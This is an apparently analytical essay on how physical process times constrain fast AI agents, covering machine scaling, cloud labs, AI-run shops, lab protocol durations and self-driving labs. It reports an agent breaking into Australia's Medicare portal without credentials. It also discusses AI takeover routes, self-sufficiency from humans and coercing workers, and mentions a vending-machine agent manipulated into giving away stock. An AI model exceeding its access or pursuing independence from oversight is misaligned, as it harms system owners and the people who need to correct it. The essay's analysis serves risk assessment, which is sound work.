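If a robot arm is made N times smaller in every dimension and moves at the same speed, each movement is N times shorter and takes 1/N of the time. The arm's acceleration has to be N times greater, but its mass falls by a factor of N³, so the force it needs falls by a factor of N². The cross-section that carries this force also shrinks by a factor of N², so the stress in the metal stays the same and the arm bends by the same proportion. Cutting a part that is N times smaller also takes 1/N of the time, because the part contains 1/N³ as much metal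 and a tool N times smaller, moving at the same speed, removes 1/N² as much per second.

With N = 5, a machine is one-fifth the size and finishes its part in one-fifth of the time, but the part weighs 1/125 as much. Together, 125 of these machines weigh the same as one full-sized machine and turn out five times as much metal per hour. This higher output per kilogram of machinery matters a great deal for machines that copy themselves, but it helps an ordinary project only if the project can use small parts.

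The engineer Carl Feynman has designed a machine around this idea. Feynman (2024), in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, describes the "Autofac", a metal shed about a metre across with a 30-centimetre robot and machine tools at a fifth of their normal size. It would make a copy of itself from steel castings, electronics and other supplied parts. He estimates that a machinist would need about a year to build a full-sized machine shop, and a professional machinist he asked agreed. Tools a fifth of the size divide the year by five, and working without rest divides it by four. He then doubles the result because the robot would be clumsier than a person:

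1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks

Half of the factors in this calculation are guesses about a robot that nobody has built, and Feynman admits he may have forgotten some specialised machine that makes tool-building much quicker than it looks. Scale alone contributes a factor of five to the tenfold speedup, so without it the copy would take about six months.

Feynman also names some exceptions. Electric motors have to become larger in proportion to the rest of the machine. Ovens scale down badly because a small one has more surface for each kilogram it heats, so it loses heat faster. For the same reason, he guesses that a steel mill can't sensibly melt less than about a cubic metre at a time. The time heat takes to spread through an object is proportional to the square of its size, so a block five times smaller cools about 25 times faster. That helps when a casting has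 to cool, but it is a problem when metal has to stay molten.

For research projects, the more serious exceptions are processes whose duration doesn't depend on size, such as cell division and many chemical reactions. The parts of a computer chip are far too small to see, but a wafer of chips still takes about three months to make because it goes through hundreds of steps in sequence.

Biology only partly supports the argument. Davidson and Hadshar's *The industrial explosion* (2025) points out that bacteria reproduce faster than larger organisms, and that small objects have more surface area relative to their weight, so they can absorb proportionally more material. But Freitas and Merkle report that the time organisms take to reproduce grows only with the fourth root of their mass. An organism five times shorter, and so 125 times lighter, would reproduce about 3.3 times faster rather than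 five times. At a thousandth of the length, it would reproduce about 180 times faster, rather than the 1,000 times that the simple rule would give.

The economist Robin Hanson claims in *The Age of Em* (2016) that a faster mind suits a proportionally smaller body. Small limbs swing and settle faster than large ones, so a fast mind doesn't have to wait for them. The book describes a future economy of "ems", or human minds copied onto computers, and an em that runs a thousand times faster than a person would have a body about a millimetre tall. By the same rule, an agent with a speed factor of six would suit a robot about 28 centimetres tall, close to the size of the one in Feynman's shed.

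A body like this would remove the delay between deciding on a movement and completing it, but falling objects would still seem slow. An object dropped from the robot's head height would reach the ground about 32 times sooner than one dropped from ours. To a mind a thousand times faster than ours, however, that fall would seem to last about 32 times longer than ours does to us. Liquids that drain or settle under their own weight would also seem slow. A millimetre-tall robot would also be of little use to a project that has to move a full-sized pump.

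### Whether every bottleneck has a way round

The most ambitious version of the view does not depend on any particular way of saving time. When Amodei argued that a major project may have a minimum length, one reader replied on an online forum that hard limits may or may not exist, but nobody could be confident that most of his bottlenecks were unavoidable. The reader's reason was that AI would put many times more intellectual work into a problem than civilisation has ever spent on any topic. The reader also thought Amodei was wrong to assume that AI would stay only slightly smarter than the best people for five to ten years. Another reader made the more specific claim that, even without advanced nanotechnology, human-like robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold compared with working through people.

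The first reply is right about how confident we can be, because Amodei's examples are methods that take a certain time today and, as he accepts, it is very hard to prove that no faster method exists. The second reply is plausible for experiments in which people spend most of the time pipetting or looking for a free machine, but not for studies of aging in mice, because robots can't make the mice age faster.

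Still, being unable to rule out a shortcut doesn't mean one is available. Binder mentions that titanium producers still use the same energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed. More intelligence might find a replacement, but project planners have to make decisions before they know whether it will. Removing all the waiting also becomes less likely as the number of slow steps grows. Suppose a project's critical path contains five slow steps, and each has an independent 80% chance that someone finds a shortcut in time. The chance of finding all five shortcuts is only about 33%. In the other cases, at least one slow step remains, though the project is almost always shorter than it would have been.

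Even a successful shortcut may come too late for the project that prompted it. The two-year project in the previous section needed eight rounds of mouse experiments. Suppose a two-week test on cells could replace each round, but developing the test and checking it against mice takes 18 months. If the project waits for the test, it takes 22 months, which saves only two. The next project can use the test from the start and takes four months. If development took more than 20 months, the first project would finish sooner with mice. An agent that can afford both should therefore start the mouse experiments while the test is in development, and switch if the test works.

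## The view that agents can work through equipment and people already in place

Kelly and Binder write mainly about projects that need something new, such as an experiment or a factory. But an agent can reach many goals with stocked goods, rented instruments, hired people and machines that are already online. People who stress this accept that physical processes have minimum times but doubt that these often matter. They think the relevant wait is the hours or days a delivery or booking takes, rather than the years it takes to build an industry.

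### Why speed favours borrowing

Suppose a project needs four weeks of thinking and one set of measurements. Buying the instrument and getting it to work takes 14 weeks, but a cloud laboratory that already owns one can return results three days after the agent places the order, including courier time.

| Route | Days if people do the thinking | Days at a speed factor of 50 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
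| Buy the instrument | 126 | 98.6 | 1.3 |
| Use the laboratory's | 31 | 3.6 | 8.7 |

Using equipment and people already in place saves 95 days in either case, and it makes the agent's speed matter far more. Amdahl's law still applies, since physical processes take up 84% of the 3.6 days, but the wait is too short to be a problem for most people with a deadline.

Much of the equipment agents would need already exists. Binder points out in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that people operate factories, direct air traffic and perform surgery from a distance, and that a sufficiently capable AI could do the same with suitable machines. But suppliers stock only what other customers already want, and an incubation takes as long in a rented incubator as in a new one. If thousands of agents book the same instrument, they will have to wait their turn.

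A very fast mind might also avoid new physical work because the material world would seem so slow. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a mind running 10,000 times as fast as a human brain. When a friend drops a teacup, the mind watches it fall towards the carpet for several hours, although a fall from table height would really seem to last a little over an hour. Meanwhile the mind can order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. If the new cup took two days to arrive, the wait would feel like 55 years. Bostrom expected such a mind to prefer digital work because of this slowness. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, sums up the mind's options as "very tiny, or virtual".

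At a speed factor of six, the same delivery would feel like 12 days, which is a much weaker deterrent. An agent can also work on something else while it waits, or its operator can switch it off until the parcel arrives. Bostrom's argument therefore gives today's agents only a mild reason to stay digital.

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, argued that a capable system would look for the quickest route to a physical result rather than accept the usual pace of physical work as fixed. It might pay for a faster courier or combine existing technologies in a way nobody had tried. If one route failed, it would take another. Early on, it would try to obtain equipment that could act on a large scale at closer to its own speed. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know which route would work.

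*Contra EY*, a forum reply, objects that until a system has such equipment, it depends on "imperfect human hands" for its real-world research. This objection has little force against the idea of paying for a faster courier, which anyone can do today. It has much more force against the idea of building new equipment, because that is a research project and may need many rounds even in a borrowed laboratory.

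### Agents that run shops

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has put agents in charge of ordinary businesses. Its shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*). The shop's manager, Luna, is an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models. *World's first AI store manager*, an episode of Kim Komando's radio show, describes how Luna received a $100,000 budget, haggled with suppliers and hired staff. Luna could start without robots or a new industry because the suppliers and job seekers already existed.

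The best-documented delay came from the agent itself. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it when the staff handbook dropped out of its working memory. By the time Luna recommended dismissing one worker, that person had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, a period of more than a month at five shifts a week. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) notes that people reviewed the decision and carried it out, although headlines said that an AI had fired someone. It also mentions that agents have difficulty acting unless someone prompts them.

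In Stockholm, Andon Labs signed the lease on a café and gave another agent, Mona, a budget and full authority over operations. Two weeks later business was booming, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), but that is a short trial, and the café also attracts curious visitors. Five months after the San Francisco shop opened, a visitor found it without customers and losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon Labs had also worked on an earlier vending machine, which went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded its agent to give away all the stock.

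In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that Claude Opus 4.5 could not yet run a profitable vending machine, for example. She blamed weak long-term memory and an inability to learn on the job. Luna's lost handbook fits that diagnosis. Developers might fix such faults with better software, but that would not make any delivery faster.

So agents can already set physical work in motion through other people, but they manage it badly. Davidson and Hadshar expect much more from this arrangement in future. In *The industrial explosion*, they imagine workers wearing phones with cameras and microphones while AI gives each of them advice in real time. Rodriguez describes a similar step, in which superintelligent systems coach unskilled people through construction tasks. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output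 about tenfold without new kinds of machine:

- Individual workers would produce about twice as much.
- Better-run organisations would contribute a factor of about three.
- Office workers who moved into manual jobs would roughly double the workforce.

The first two factors come largely from gaps between average and top performers, so they depend on the assumption that good advice can close those gaps. The third does little for a project that already has enough workers. All three describe output, not the time that physical processes take. A well-coached crew may pour a foundation in half the time, but the concrete will take just as long to harden.

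### The Medicare breach

Agents can have some real-world effects without any new physical work. According to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026), OpenAI's researchers asked an agent in June 2026 to research public spending on medicines. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses e-mails and text messages that the government released to reconstruct what followed.

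The agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around four or five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a Medicare statistics portal. It got the server to run its instructions without an account or password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. It also created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

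People took far longer to respond. OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of agent runs and had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. Staff there saw the message about 35 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September and called it unacceptable.

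The agent needed no delivery, laboratory or hired help, because the government had already installed the server and connected it to the internet. The barrier it got past was a rule about who could see the data, which software enforced badly, and not a minimum time set by a physical process. This is a further reason to keep permits and access controls out of calculations of physical time, because they may look like long delays on a project plan but not delay an agent that ignores them.

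### Independence from people

An agent that can break into a server still relies on people to keep its own servers running. To last without human help, AI systems would need power, chips, repair crews and factories. These take time to build and are hard to hide, so physical process times may give some protection against loss of control, in which AI systems act beyond people's ability to correct them.

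In what they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar of the research group Forethought say that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure. Other things being equal, faster industrial growth would therefore allow a takeover sooner. They state this briefly and don't show what share of the possible routes it covers.

Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* puts more weight on what AI could do without bodies. It asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. It argues that we would be right to worry about them, so we should also worry about AIs without bodies. The comparison is useful for judging how much damage such a group could do, but less useful for judging how long it could last, because people on another planet would have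 their own food and power, while today's AIs run in data centres that people supply and maintain.

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and supporting machines that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. It would have to maintain the power supply and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and replace whatever wore out. The skills alone wouldn't be enough, because if people were still building and maintaining the power plants when they died, an AI that knew how to do that work might not get enough robots working in time.

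In another Planned Obsolescence essay, Cotra calls a sector's machines "adequate" once they can produce something, however little, without people. She writes that most industries are far from this point. Tractors and harvesters multiply what farmers produce, for example, but they would produce nothing if all the people stopped work. She thinks AI research is already close to adequacy, and that making chips and power plants would come later because AI would have to run equipment in many more places.

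In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, debate when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about physical time. Cotra doubts that physical bottlenecks, regulation or habit would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI has the necessary skills. By then, she expects earlier systems to have automated much of the supply chain. Lee thinks that a robot with all the relevant human abilities would take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable machines. His main example is Starship, whose sidewalk delivery robots seemed to work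 well six years ago and still aren't everywhere. He can't say exactly why the company hasn't grown faster, but he suspects that thin profit margins are part of the reason. The example therefore shows that working machines can spread slowly, but not that factories held them back.

They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Production times would still limit the number of attempts. If each attempt meant waiting three months for a finished wafer, ten years would allow only 40 attempts in sequence. Tests on single steps would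 be quicker, so the pace of learning would depend heavily on how early in production faults show up.

However, full independence from people may be the wrong threshold for judging the danger. Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. She asks whether a thousand unskilled workers, with cameras on their heads and AI speaking through their earpieces, might one day be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee expects the number to stay far higher, because the tasks that robots can't do are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. The number matters because a few thousand people might help an AI willingly or under coercion, while tens of millions would be much harder to control.

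Cotra also thinks that AI systems might take over and keep control while still depending on people for important physical work. They would need to become self-sufficient only before killing everyone, since otherwise they would lose the workers they depend on. The slowness of physical processes is therefore a better protection against AI systems killing everyone than against a takeover that leaves people alive and working.

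Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own production because it would be faster and cheaper. People would then build most of the infrastructure for ordinary commercial reasons before any system tried to escape their control, so a visible factory would not necessarily be a warning. If a complete supply chain takes ten years to build and companies have already spent eight years on it, only two years of delay remain.

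Even a real delay helps only if people notice the problem before the delay ends. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to document the breach. At that pace, a three-day delivery would give no protection, and a factory that took three months to build would leave about five weeks to respond. People would probably notice a factory sooner than a line in a computer log, but they would also have to recognise what the factory was for.

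### Which aims have to wait

Physical processes delay some aims far more than others. In the table below, the shorter waits are illustrative, the factory times are Binder's estimates, and the last row reflects the range between Cotra's and Lee's estimates.

| Aim | Physical work | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|
| Copy data or change a website | None beyond running existing computers | Seconds to hours |
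| Have someone inspect a nearby site | A person travels there | Hours |
| Fill a shop with standard goods | Suppliers deliver from stock | Days |
| Measure a set of samples | A laboratory uses equipment it already owns | Days, plus any incubation or cure |
| Learn how a new drug affects mice | Researchers run one or more rounds of experiments | Months to years |
| Open a factory | Crews build it and install machines | 1 to 2 years now, perhaps 3 to 6 months with robots |
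| Sustain AI without people | Robots run mines, power plants and chip factories | Possibly under 10 years, possibly never |

An aim can move up the table if the agent finds a substitute. A company that wants more of a standard product may be able to rent an idle production line instead of building a factory, but a team that wants to know how a new drug affects mice has to run the experiment unless someone has already collected the data.

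Researchers could measure how often agents can find a substitute. They could give two groups of agents the same 100 goals, drawn at random from real requests. One group could use only stocked goods, existing equipment and hired people. The other could also order custom parts and build new facilities. If the restricted group reached 90 goals within a week and the other group reached 92, physical process times would rarely limit that kind of work. The researchers should record the cause of every wait, so that they don't count an agent's lost handbook or an unanswered e-mail as process time.

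To measure progress toward self-sufficiency, Cotra wants someone to map the whole AI supply chain and track how many people it needs each year. She would also watch progress in robot hands and the share of physical tasks that machines perform at companies such as the chip maker TSMC. Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, their cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid rise in the number of even mediocre humanoid robots would make him think self-sufficiency could come relatively soon.

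Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes estimating how long AI workers would take to develop a technology that doesn't exist yet. The estimate starts from a precise definition of the technology and stated assumptions about how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machines they control. The only public example it identifies is Binder's work on solar power. The most useful variation would change only the assumed speed. If making the agents a hundred times faster shortens development by only a few weeks, physical steps account for nearly all of the remaining time.

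## How long laboratory experiments take and what automation has saved

Laboratory work is a good test of these views because published protocols give the duration of each step. Agents can already send experiments to robots, so the time the steps require can be compared with the time whole projects have taken.

### One gene, one protein

One of the most common jobs in biology is to put a gene into bacteria so that they make the protein it encodes. The gene usually sits on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and the host is usually *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium that grows well in the laboratory. *Purification of Low‐Complexity Domain Proteins FUS, EWSR1, and Their Fusions* gives the process times below. The handling time is an estimate, and the queue times assume a researcher who starts at 9 a.m. on Monday and doesn't come in at night.

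| Step | Duration | Kind of time |
|---|---|---|
| Thaw the cells and chill them with the plasmid | 1 hour | Process |
| Heat the cells briefly so that they take up the plasmid | 3 minutes | Process |
| Let the cells recover in warm broth | 1 hour | Process |
| Pipette the cells and spread them on a plate | About 10 minutes | Handling |
| Cells grow into colonies | 16 hours | Process |
| Colonies wait until late afternoon | 14 hours | Queue |
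| One colony grows in a flask | 16 hours | Process |
| Cells grow in a litre of fresh broth | 2 to 3 hours | Process |
| Cells make the protein at 17 °C | 16 hours | Process |
| Flask waits until morning | 5 to 6 hours | Queue |
| Spin the cells out of the broth | 20 minutes | Process |

The researcher leaves the colonies until late afternoon because a flask started then is ready when they arrive the next day. They harvest the cells on Thursday morning, 72 hours after starting. The steps take about 53 hours, so a robot that works at night would save 19 hours and finish the work about 1.4 times as fast. The cells are growing or making protein for more than 51 of the 53 hours, so a faster pipetting arm would save only minutes.

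These figures leave out the wait for a new gene to arrive from a supplier, which takes from a few days to a few weeks, and the purification and testing of the protein, which often take another day or more. *Protocol for recombinant expression in E. coli and purification of iBoost vaccine* gives 4 to 22 hours for the step in which the cells make the protein, while *Irreversible light-activated SpyLigation mediates split-protein assembly in 4D* allows five to six days for an *E. coli* procedure with the same three overnight steps. Many steps last 16 hours because that fits between one working day and the next, so part of the process time is a matter of convenience.

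### How fast cells, animals and people respond

If a population of cells doubles every *d* hours, one cell becomes N cells after *d* × log₂N hours. Growing ten million cells from one, roughly enough for a visible colony, takes about 23 doublings. The bacterial doubling times below come from *Is faster always better?* (Brückner, Scherer and colleagues, 2026), and the others are typical textbook values.

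| Cells | Doubling time in good conditions | From one cell to ten million |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a marine bacterium | About 10 minutes | 4 hours |
| *E. coli* | About 20 minutes | 8 hours |
| Baker's yeast | About 90 minutes | 35 hours |
| Human cells in a dish | About 24 hours | 23 days |

A team can save some of this time by starting with more cells. A thousand times as many saves ten doublings, which is over three hours for *E. coli* and ten days for human cells. But this doesn't help when every cell has to descend from a single edited one. Binder assumes no improvement in cell culture for biological drugs because of growth rates like these.

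Animal experiments take even longer. A mouse is pregnant for about three weeks and its young need another six to eight to mature, so each generation takes at least nine weeks. In standard safety studies, rodents often receive a drug for 28 or 90 days. Studies of whether a drug causes cancer in rats usually last two years, which is most of a rat's life.

According to the US Food and Drug Administration, phase 1 human trials, which test safety, typically last several months. Phase 2 trials, which look for signs of benefit, typically last several months to two years, and phase 3 trials, which test the drug's effectiveness in many patients, one to four years. These lengths include both process time and queue time. A trial that has to follow each patient for a year and takes two years to recruit them all lasts three years. With four times as many clinics, it could recruit in six months and finish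 in a year and a half, but it couldn't finish in less than a year.

### The mRNA vaccine

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is a well-known case of fast design followed by slow testing. It uses messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, in this case the virus's spike. Chinese researchers made the virus's genetic sequence public on 11 January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health finalized the vaccine's sequence two days later.

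| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design the sequence | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Make and check the first doses, prepare a trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Test in small groups, prepare the large trial | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Run the large trial until its first result | 27 July to 16 November | 112 |

Design took 2 of the 310 days, so instant design would have shortened the project by less than 1%. The total is still within the year that Amodei assumes for a highly effective drug. The developers kept it that short partly by preparing each stage before the previous one had finished.

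Only part of the last 112 days was process time. Volunteers got two doses 28 days apart, and the main analysis counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second dose, so no one could contribute to the result until at least 42 days after their first dose. The rest of the time went on recruiting about 30,000 people and waiting for enough of them to fall ill. The first result was based on 95 cases. Twice as many volunteers would have produced cases about twice as fast, so money and organisation could have shortened this part of the wait. Shortening the 42 days would have required a different dosing schedule or a different way of judging success.

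The two days of design also depended on years of earlier work. Researchers studying related coronaviruses had already found how to hold the spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognize. Without those experiments, even a fast designer would have had to guess which shape worked.

### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published an experiment in which a language model, GPT-5, ran many rounds of laboratory work to find the cheapest recipe for making a green fluorescent protein. The protein glows, so a machine can measure how much of it a recipe has produced. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes the methods. The experiment used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and lysate (the contents of broken-open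 cells) instead of in living cells.

In each round, GPT-5 designed 384-well plates, each holding 78 recipes in four copies. Software rejected any design the robots couldn't carry out. The robots then mixed the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured the glow, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

| Round | Plates | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 146 | GPT-5 began without example recipes; staff reformulated some ingredients to make results more consistent |
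| Step 1 | 32 | GPT-5 could use the first results |
| Step 2 | 64 | Staff bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| Step 3 | 48 | GPT-5 got internet access, analysis tools and a paper on the previous record; staff had improved the DNA and lysate |
| Step 4 | 62 | Little |
| Step 5 | 128 | Staff scored designs against an expert checklist |

The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 recipes and 580 plates over the six rounds. Smith and colleagues report the same totals for the whole six months, but only 29,527 recipes and 480 plates for the rounds.

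The reactions took up little of those six months. Each usually ran for 20 hours at 30 °C. When the laboratory was busy, plates sometimes stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours, so as much as a third of the apparent process time was spent waiting. Some plates instead spent six hours in a shaking incubator, depending on which instruments were free.

Smith and colleagues give no dates for individual rounds, but steps 3 to 5 took two months together, about 20 days each on average. That leaves about four months for the first three rounds and the changes of materials between them. If all the plates in a round had incubated at once, the last three rounds would have needed only 60 hours of incubation, about 4% of the two months. If the 238 plates had incubated one after another for 20 hours each, they would have needed 198 days. The real schedule must lie between these, depending on how many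 plates the incubators could hold and how fast the robots could fill them.

The remaining time included a lot of human work, although nobody has published how long each part took. Staff grew the bacteria for the lysate, broke them open and froze the product. They ordered plasmid DNA from an outside company, prepared stock solutions and checked by hand which ones formed solid particles. They also wrote the robots' protocols and the rules for valid designs. Eight people are credited with preparing, loading and unloading materials and doing the manual experiments, and six with monitoring the laboratory remotely. People also retested the best recipes in small tubes. These follow-up reactions, which showed the 40% saving, ran for another 20 hours.

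GPT-5 made fundamental design errors in only two of the 480 plates, one of them a mistake in converting units. Each error ruined one plate while dozens of others continued, whereas the bad workshop drawing in the earlier example wasted a whole round.

It is harder to tell how much GPT-5 contributed to the result, because the largest improvement came in Step 3, when the team had changed the model's tools, its reading material and the raw materials at once. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory held the previous record, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own (Buntz, 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*). But before it saw Jewett's paper, GPT-5 had suggested replacing an expensive ingredient with a cheaper, related one, a swap central to the earlier record.

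The experiment shows a large increase in scale. It involved about 24 times as many recipes as the 1,231 that Buntz says led to the previous record. It doesn't measure a speed-up, because nobody ran the same search with human designers. Smith and colleagues believe they couldn't have worked at this scale and speed without the autonomous laboratory. That is plausible, but a conventional optimisation program connected to the same robots would have been a useful comparison.

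### What self-driving laboratories have sped up

Ginkgo's setup is one form of self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses experiments, robots run them and the results guide the next choice. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) traces the design to Eve, a robot scientist for drug discovery. Such laboratories now study catalysts, materials and proteins, among other things.

The most common measure of their speed does not count days. It is the acceleration factor:

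acceleration factor = experiments needed by the reference method / experiments needed by the software

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected published values for how many times more experiments a reference method needs than a self-driving lab to reach the same result. The median was 6, and the range was 1.3 to 100. The reference method was usually random choice, which is a weak comparison because few chemists choose experiments at random. Most comparisons also replayed old data instead of running new experiments. The advantage over people can be small. In a simulated search for the best temperature for a synthesis, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed 10. In another comparison, 50 chemists were ahead of the software after five experiments and behind it, on average, by the fifteenth.

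Running fewer experiments doesn't necessarily save time. Suppose a reaction takes a day, and a random search needs 60 trials where the software needs 10, an acceleration factor of 6. If all 60 random trials fit on one plate, they finish in a day. The software's 10 trials take ten days if it waits for each result before choosing the next, so it saves materials but takes nine days longer. It saves time only when the laboratory can run few trials at once, or when there are far too many possibilities to try together.

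Two protein projects allow a better comparison, because their papers give the length of both a round and the whole project. Rapp, Bremer and Romero (2024), in *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape*, built SAMPLE, a system that looks for heat-tolerant enzymes. It joins ready-made pieces of DNA in an hour, copies the result in another, makes the protein without living cells in three and tests it in three more. Including the time between steps, a round takes nine hours. Singh, Lane and colleagues, in *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering*, used iBioFAB, a robotic laboratory at the University of Illinois, to improve two enzymes in living *E. coli*. A round includes several overnight steps and takes up to a week.

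| Project | Laboratory time per round | Rounds | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMPLE | 9 to 10 hours | 20 | Just under 6 months |
| iBioFAB | Up to 7 days | 4 | 4 weeks |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo, Steps 3 to 5 | Usually a 20-hour reaction, plus set-up and measurement | 3 | 2 months |

A SAMPLE round took ten hours, far less than an iBioFAB round, but in practice SAMPLE averaged about nine days per round, compared with seven for iBioFAB. Its 20 rounds required 200 hours in total, less than 5% of the six months the project took. Running continuously, SAMPLE could have finished in one to two weeks, but a shipping delay stopped work for two and a half months, and breakdowns, downtime and restocking took up most of the remaining time.

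Rapp and colleagues estimate that people using standard methods would need 6 to 12 months for similar experiments. By that estimate, SAMPLE was one to two times as fast. They think it could do the same work in two months with better planning, which would make it three to six times as fast.

iBioFAB kept to its schedule partly because Singh and colleagues removed a check. Laboratories often send each altered gene for sequencing before they use it, to confirm that it contains the intended change. The team developed a more reliable way to make the changes and skipped this step during the project. When they sequenced a sample of the genes, about 95% were correct. They accepted that roughly one result in twenty might describe the wrong protein, and in return they never had to stop and wait for sequencing.

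*The convergent laboratory* (2026) reports a larger speed-up in chemistry. A team led by Sargent found a record-setting catalyst for turning carbon dioxide into propylene in 5 weeks, compared with an estimated 60 weeks by conventional methods. The robots could test 30 catalysts in two hours, and human experts helped guide the software. A twelvefold gain is believable when each test is short and people used to do the tests separately, but it is based on an estimate of the conventional time, just as SAMPLE's comparison is based on an estimate of the human time.

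Other laboratories mainly use automation to add capacity. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* describes Genesis, a planned system that would grow yeast in 1,000 tiny reactors side by side. People still have to fix automated laboratories when something breaks, whatever the hour. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that run around the clock on work from battery chemistry to cancer therapies.

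The number of rounds varies as much as their length. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes a system that improved a DNA-copying enzyme in three rounds. SAMPLE ran four copies of its software on the same problem, and one found heat-tolerant enzymes by round 7 while another needed 17 rounds. Small measurement errors at the start had sent each copy in a different direction. A team in a hurry could therefore run several searches at once and stop when the first succeeds. It might not need a search at all, since SAMPLE had only 1,352 possible proteins to choose from, and Rapp and colleagues note that a laboratory could measure all of them for some tests.

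### Substitutes for slow biology

*Cell-free systems* replace cell growth with a chemical reaction, which is why SAMPLE can finish a round in nine hours. Laboratories must still grow cells beforehand to make the extract used in the reaction. *Characterizing Cell-Free Transcription and Translation Dynamics with Nucleic Acid–Based Assays* describes a four-day procedure for making the extract, which begins with two 16-hour periods of growing *E. coli*. Because the extract keeps in a freezer, a laboratory can make it in bulk before a project starts, so those four days don't delay the project. However, cell-free systems can produce too little protein or fold it badly, which is partly why Singh and colleagues chose living cells. Cell-free systems also can't show how a protein affects a living cell.

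*Faster organisms* shorten growth time. According to *High-cell-density cultivation of Vibrio natriegens in a low-chloride chemically defined medium*, growing *E. coli* takes up to 90% of the time in routine gene cloning. At 90%, if a bacterium that divides twice as fast halved the growth time, the work would take 55% as long, a speed-up of 1.8. *Efficient natural plasmid transformation of Vibrio natriegens enables zero-capital molecular biology* describes a trial in which researchers began adding a plasmid to *V. natriegens* at 9 a.m. and saw colonies by 3:30 p.m. They started a liquid culture that afternoon and had plenty of cells by 9 a.m. the next day. In the Monday-to-Thursday schedule above, *E. coli* reaches that point a day later. The *V. natriegens* culture was probably ready well before morning, so a robot working overnight would gain more from the faster growth than a person would.

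Brückner and colleagues are cautious about using the species to make proteins. It needs added salt, which can corrode equipment, and more than twice as much oxygen as *E. coli*. In one test in a two-litre reactor, extra oxygen produced more cells but not much more protein. Methods that biologists have refined in *E. coli* for decades may also need adjusting for this species, which would take more rounds of experiments.

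*Early markers* can shorten human trials. Researchers in HIV trials measure the amount of virus in the blood after several months instead of waiting to see who becomes ill or dies. The US regulator later used a similar shortcut for COVID-19 boosters. On 30 June 2022, it asked manufacturers for boosters that matched newer variants, and it authorised them 62 days later, on 31 August. It relied on antibody levels in people who had received a closely related booster, tests in mice, and results from earlier trials of the original vaccines, rather than waiting for volunteers in another large trial to catch the disease.

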